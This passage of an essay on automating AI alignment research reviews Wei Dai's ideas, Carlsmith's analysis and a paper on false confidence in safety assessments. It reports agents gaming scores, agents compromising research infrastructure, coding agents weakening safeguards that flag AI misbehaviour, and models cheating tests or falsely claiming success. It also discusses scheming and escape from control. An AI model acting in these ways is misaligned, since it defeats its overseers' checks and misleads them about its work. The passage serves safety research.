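The clearest change is in autonomy, which Dai rated "Low", meaning that a person stays in the loop. Anthropic's agents had high autonomy within a project. People set the problem and inspected the results afterwards, but the agents worked for days choosing their own methods, running their own experiments and deciding what to try next. Autonomy is more mixed in OpenAI's daily work, where staff still often have to intervene in longer tasks.

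Access has changed almost as much. Dai assumed that only a few people would be able to use the assistants, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell capable models to the public, and Anthropic has published the code for both experiments. At April's prices, a competitor could run a similar team of nine agents for about $200 an hour, which removes much of the advantage that controlled access would give a leading project. Developers still have some control over the most capable models, since outsiders cannot, for instance, train an unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

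Dai also rated the difficulty of the safety problems "Low". Events around the experiments suggest that this rating is now too low, although the experiments were not meant to measure how hard it is to make the assistants themselves safe. Agents gamed their scores even in small, closely watched settings. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and shut down part of its training system until it could add restrictions. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AIs, as EconoTimes reported. These assistants are considerably less limited than the ones Dai had in mind.

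The August experiment bears only indirectly on how much capability a project can give up for safety, which Dai rated "Some". It shows that some fixes for known failures reduced performance only slightly on three tests of ability. OpenAI's experience is more relevant. In August, the company confined its new Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total for the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed hardly changed. The company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, so it could evidently tolerate some delay.

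The experiments provide no evidence on the other three rows. They did not test reliance on human safety, since people chose the problems and the scores in advance and nobody examined whether working with the agents changed anyone's judgement or values. They involved no rival project, so they cannot show how large a lead the scenario needs or whether agents would extend it. They did not test global coordination either. Dai's scenario assumes no such coordination, and OpenAI's proposal to require companies to publish their progress toward self-improving AI is much weaker than an agreement to stop unaligned competitors.

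## Philosophy and other research that people cannot easily check

Anthropic's agents did well on alignment problems that came with a score, but many questions that matter to the outcome have none. For years, Dai has worried most about the philosophical ones. "AI Safety 'Success Stories'" does not mention philosophy; Dai raises this worry in his other writing. The worry bears on whether faster technical research is enough to set up a good outcome.

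### Why technical help may not be enough

An AI could do what people intend and still produce a terrible result, because people would have to decide what to intend. They would need to know what their values really are and whether those values are worth acting on. They would need some idea of which beings are conscious, and whether computer programs can be. Before letting AIs make binding commitments for them, they would need a sound decision theory, an account of what makes a choice rational. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, from early 2019, Dai warned that a powerful civilization guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of value.

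Metaphilosophy studies what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. That makes it very general but painfully slow, and some problems have stayed open for thousands of years. A proof can end an argument in mathematics, perhaps after a round or two of repairs, but there may be no number of rounds that is always enough to settle a philosophical question. Dai compares philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its answer. Even if the computer will eventually settle on the right answer, observers can't tell whether it has done so yet.

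He therefore doubts that developers can get good philosophy by training AI to imitate it. In his simple model, philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both. Training an AI to evaluate arguments as people do, then searching for the arguments it rates highest, would leave out the other two parts. Those are much harder to learn because there are few examples of people having good new ideas, and changes in a philosopher's outlook happen out of sight.

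One commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they consistently agreed with each other and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had tested because nobody yet knew the class existed.

*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's weakness at philosophy to its weakness at drawing hands. Image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often gave people six fingers or two thumbs. Good images of hands were scarce in the training data, as good philosophy is. But anyone can see that a hand is wrong, and developers can take more photographs of hands, while they have no such remedy for philosophy. Dai later noted that AI had become much better at drawing hands, as one would expect from his analogy, since hands are the easier problem.

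A commenter objected that people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would not hand power to them, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But mistakes are easiest to demonstrate in mathematics. The commenter also asked why bad philosophy was more pressing than other problems, such as economic policies that only look good. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies.

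Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) is more optimistic. It points out that AIs could do philosophy quickly because it needs no contact with the physical world, and that they can presumably copy whatever lets people gain philosophical knowledge. Dai has also considered whether AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because science has to wait for experiments. But producing arguments faster does not make them easier to judge. Dai pictures a debate as an exponentially growing tree of arguments and counterarguments. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree already disagree about the conclusion. AIs could expand it until nobody has time to read it, and people would be tempted to let the AIs decide. Dai thinks AIs could even slow philosophical progress if they are better at persuading people than at finding the truth.

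Alignment training might make this worse. Philosophers disagree about the nature of values, so Dai thinks a competent alignment researcher, human or AI, should be uncertain about it. But an AI that takes this uncertainty seriously can't be sure it ought to serve human values, because there may, for instance, be an objective morality that conflicts with human wishes. Training an AI to be reliably aligned could therefore teach it to avoid or distort this kind of reasoning.

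One reader replied that a single AI need not do everything. Some systems could do philosophy without acting on their conclusions, others could use the results to plan on behalf of people, and simple tools could follow instructions without philosophical skill. The reader was unsure whether this would remove the conflict. Dividing the work this way suits the Research Assistant, since the assistants are supposed to have little autonomy, but people would still have to judge whether the philosophy was good.

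### The exchange with Jan Leike

Dai raised the problem in the comments on Leike's 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*. He wrote that people are very prone to accepting bad philosophical ideas, but over the long run they somehow make progress together. AI could make this weakness worse and disrupt that progress.

Leike's plan relied on research being easier to judge than to produce, and he accepted that philosophy might be an exception. He could easily imagine an AI writing a persuasive manifesto that was very hard to refute, but found it harder to imagine equally misleading claims about mathematics or experimental data. He doubted, though, that preventing the most serious misalignment would require solving many new philosophical problems. He counted much of decision theory as part of making models capable. He also thought that, if the long-run future is what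 matters most, people could wait a while before settling which beings' interests count morally.

Dai replied that even a short list of unsolved problems could be serious. If AIs make important commitments using a bad decision theory, people could lose much of the future's value, whether one calls that a failure of alignment or of capability. He also doubted that the question of moral status could wait, because people might be wrong to put the long-run future first and someone would soon make persuasive arguments for giving AIs legal rights. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai has since added that solving the problem of AI welfare may depend on understanding consciousness. He thinks at least one such problem will probably remain unsolved unless AI development pauses for decades.

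He also asked Leike how likely training AIs to do philosophy was to work, clearly fail, or only appear to work. Developers might notice a clear failure only after AIs had reached human level in everything else. Dai suggested training AIs in parallel on all the kinds of reasoning that alignment needs, so that developers could see earlier if philosophy was falling behind. That would not help if the AI's bad arguments convinced its evaluators.

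### Illegible problems and bad strategy

Dai's *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a more general account of why such problems get so little attention. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release before it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well allow the release anyway.

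Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good, or even harm, because it removes a reason to delay releasing AIs and so leaves less time for the illegible problems. The ten failures that Anthropic's agents treated are very legible, since public benchmarks measure them. If Dai is right, agents that fix such failures could lead to the earlier release of AIs with dangers that nobody has noticed.

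The argument holds only if leaders wait for solutions to legible problems, but companies have released many models that people could still jailbreak. Dai also mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that solving a legible problem can build the knowledge needed for a less legible one.

Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he listed his own attempts and noted that many of the problems are philosophical. He hoped that future AI advisers might explain them to the people in charge. But the advisers would need to be good at philosophy, and Dai thinks most people still don't see that as a safety problem.

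In December 2025 Dai argued that people are also terrible at strategy, and that AIs may be too. His example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan, around 2013, to build a Friendly AI that would change the world. He thinks there were good arguments against the plan that held even if alignment turned out to be easy. One was that a small team working quickly and in secret could easily miss dangers. He asked why more people had not argued against the plan at the time.

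Dai is concerned mainly with grand strategy, such as how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI. He expects that AI companies will improve operational strategy (planning for concrete tasks) anyway. Grand strategy, like philosophy, gets little real-world feedback. But in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he suggests that it may be much easier to improve than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and AIs can build on their skill at lower-level planning.

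Dai hopes that strategically competent AIs would recognize that it is too dangerous for AIs to keep improving themselves, and would help people arrange a pause. If those AIs were misaligned, the same skill would help them take over. A commenter also pointed out that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they cannot coordinate the world. Better advice would not give them the power to do so, but it might help a leading project decide what to do with its lead, a question that cannot be settled by running experiments faster.

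### Research that experiments and proofs can check

How much of this difficulty extends to alignment research depends on how people can evaluate the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research. The first aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. The second, which he calls normal science, has no single number to improve, but people can check it with experiments or mathematical proofs. The third is conceptual research, which people can only evaluate by thinking and arguing about it.

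Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people check it, not on how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith classifies much alignment research as normal science. The conceptual part includes identifying dangers that experiments can't yet reveal, choosing an overall strategy, and making the case that a system is safe.

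People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, although Carlsmith sees some reasons for hope. Philosophers often agree on what counts as good work even when they disagree about the answer. In 2025, Carlsmith already thought the best AIs were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

He mainly hopes that AIs can first automate the empirical research and then use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual work. For example, one AI could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, while researchers measure which forms of debate lead an uninformed judge to the truth. Physicists who know little string theory could use AIs to try to reproduce recent results that were not in the AIs' training data. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and see whether AI assistance helps. These experiments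 would be useful, but a method that catches planted mistakes may still miss other kinds of mistakes that nobody knows how to plant.

A reader of the essay argued that even normal science depends on conceptual insight. The reader's example was two published figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical messengers, which differ by a factor of about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures, so someone has to realize that one experiment does not measure what it seems to. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests this explanation, people can probably test it.

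The reader then raised a harder problem, which is that nobody can verify an AI's report that an analysis is missing nothing important. A person can usually check a claim that a particular thing is missing. Carlsmith answered that other fields have the same problem and companies there have strong reasons to solve it, and the reader roughly agreed. But in safety research, there may be no chance to correct the mistake if the AI overlooks something such as a way for its successor to escape control.

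### False confidence without scheming

In a related 2026 comment, Dai distinguished two ways an AI that takes over alignment research could fail. It might not try very hard, perhaps because it cares more about appearing to succeed, or it might try hard but be bad at difficult alignment problems and make innocent mistakes. Dai suspects that innocent mistakes could be the more serious danger because they are harder to recognize. People can often catch an AI cutting corners on easy tasks, but an honest AI may offer a wrong solution that looks right to everyone, including itself.

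In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain how this could lead a developer to release a dangerous AI. They imagine a series of increasingly capable agents, each of which helps people research how to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent, which then helps assess its successor.

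Bowkis and colleagues are worried about an assessment that is convincing but wrong. They assume that the first agent is not scheming, and they set aside cases in which the research finds no way to align the next agent, because the developer would at least know that.

The assessment depends on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, but their judgement is systematically flawed on the hard-to-supervise ones. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that an invisible "aether" carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence.

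Two of these tasks are especially important for safety. Developers have to judge how well honesty tests, probes of an AI's internal workings and experiments on weaker models predict its behavior after release. They then have to combine all the evidence into one probability.

People make mistakes in both tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. When developers train AIs on human approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. AIs may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming_test" in a file name and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later research may use arguments that people can't follow, and reviewers may have to hurry because there is so much of it.

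Mistakes by current models are often easier to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. The paper's concern is harder tasks, where reviewers have no comparable way to check the work.

Correct research can also create false confidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks an agent has a 50 percent chance of scheming. Ten papers then each double the odds that it is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and are worthless if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of scheming is about 5 percent, roughly fifty times as high. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely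 reduce that chance.

Because copies of one AI have the same training, they may share more assumptions than human researchers do, including some that nobody has identified. A reader of the paper compared this with the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations between loans using data from a period when house prices only rose, and checking each calculation more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

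People may discover such errors only after a release, so Bowkis and colleagues want agents that do these tasks well the first time. They discuss two ways to train such agents.

One approach is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check, and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, researchers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then design better ones. But the training may not help if those tests don't measure honesty. Researchers who can't judge the harder task also can't directly measure whether the skill has carried over.

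The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing possible improvements on problems where the right answer is known. Non-experts could use AI to judge questions that experts can already answer, or agents could try to continue research projects whose results appeared after their training. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another looks for them. Agents could also condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check.

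One commenter thought the paper overstated the risk of false confidence, because people who know that AI research contains hidden errors will trust it less. Millions of AI papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones, so they would lose much of the benefit of automation but would not be badly misled. That seems plausible for a cautious project, but a project afraid of losing its lead would be under pressure to trust the research more.

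### Testing AI judgement of safety research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AIs judge proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals and uses only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced people.

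The test had only 92 pairs. Someone flipping a coin would get 60 percent or more about once in 25 attempts, so Fable 5's advantage over chance may be partly luck.

The test measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would lead to good research. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 seemed to do little reasoning and had no web search. Both the experts and Fable 5 might do better with more time and resources.

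Baig and colleagues also used only proposals for empirical research, the kind Carlsmith expects people to be able to check, so a perfect score would not show that an AI could do philosophy or produce a reliable safety assessment. Agreement with experts is a weaker standard for those tasks because the experts may share mistakes.
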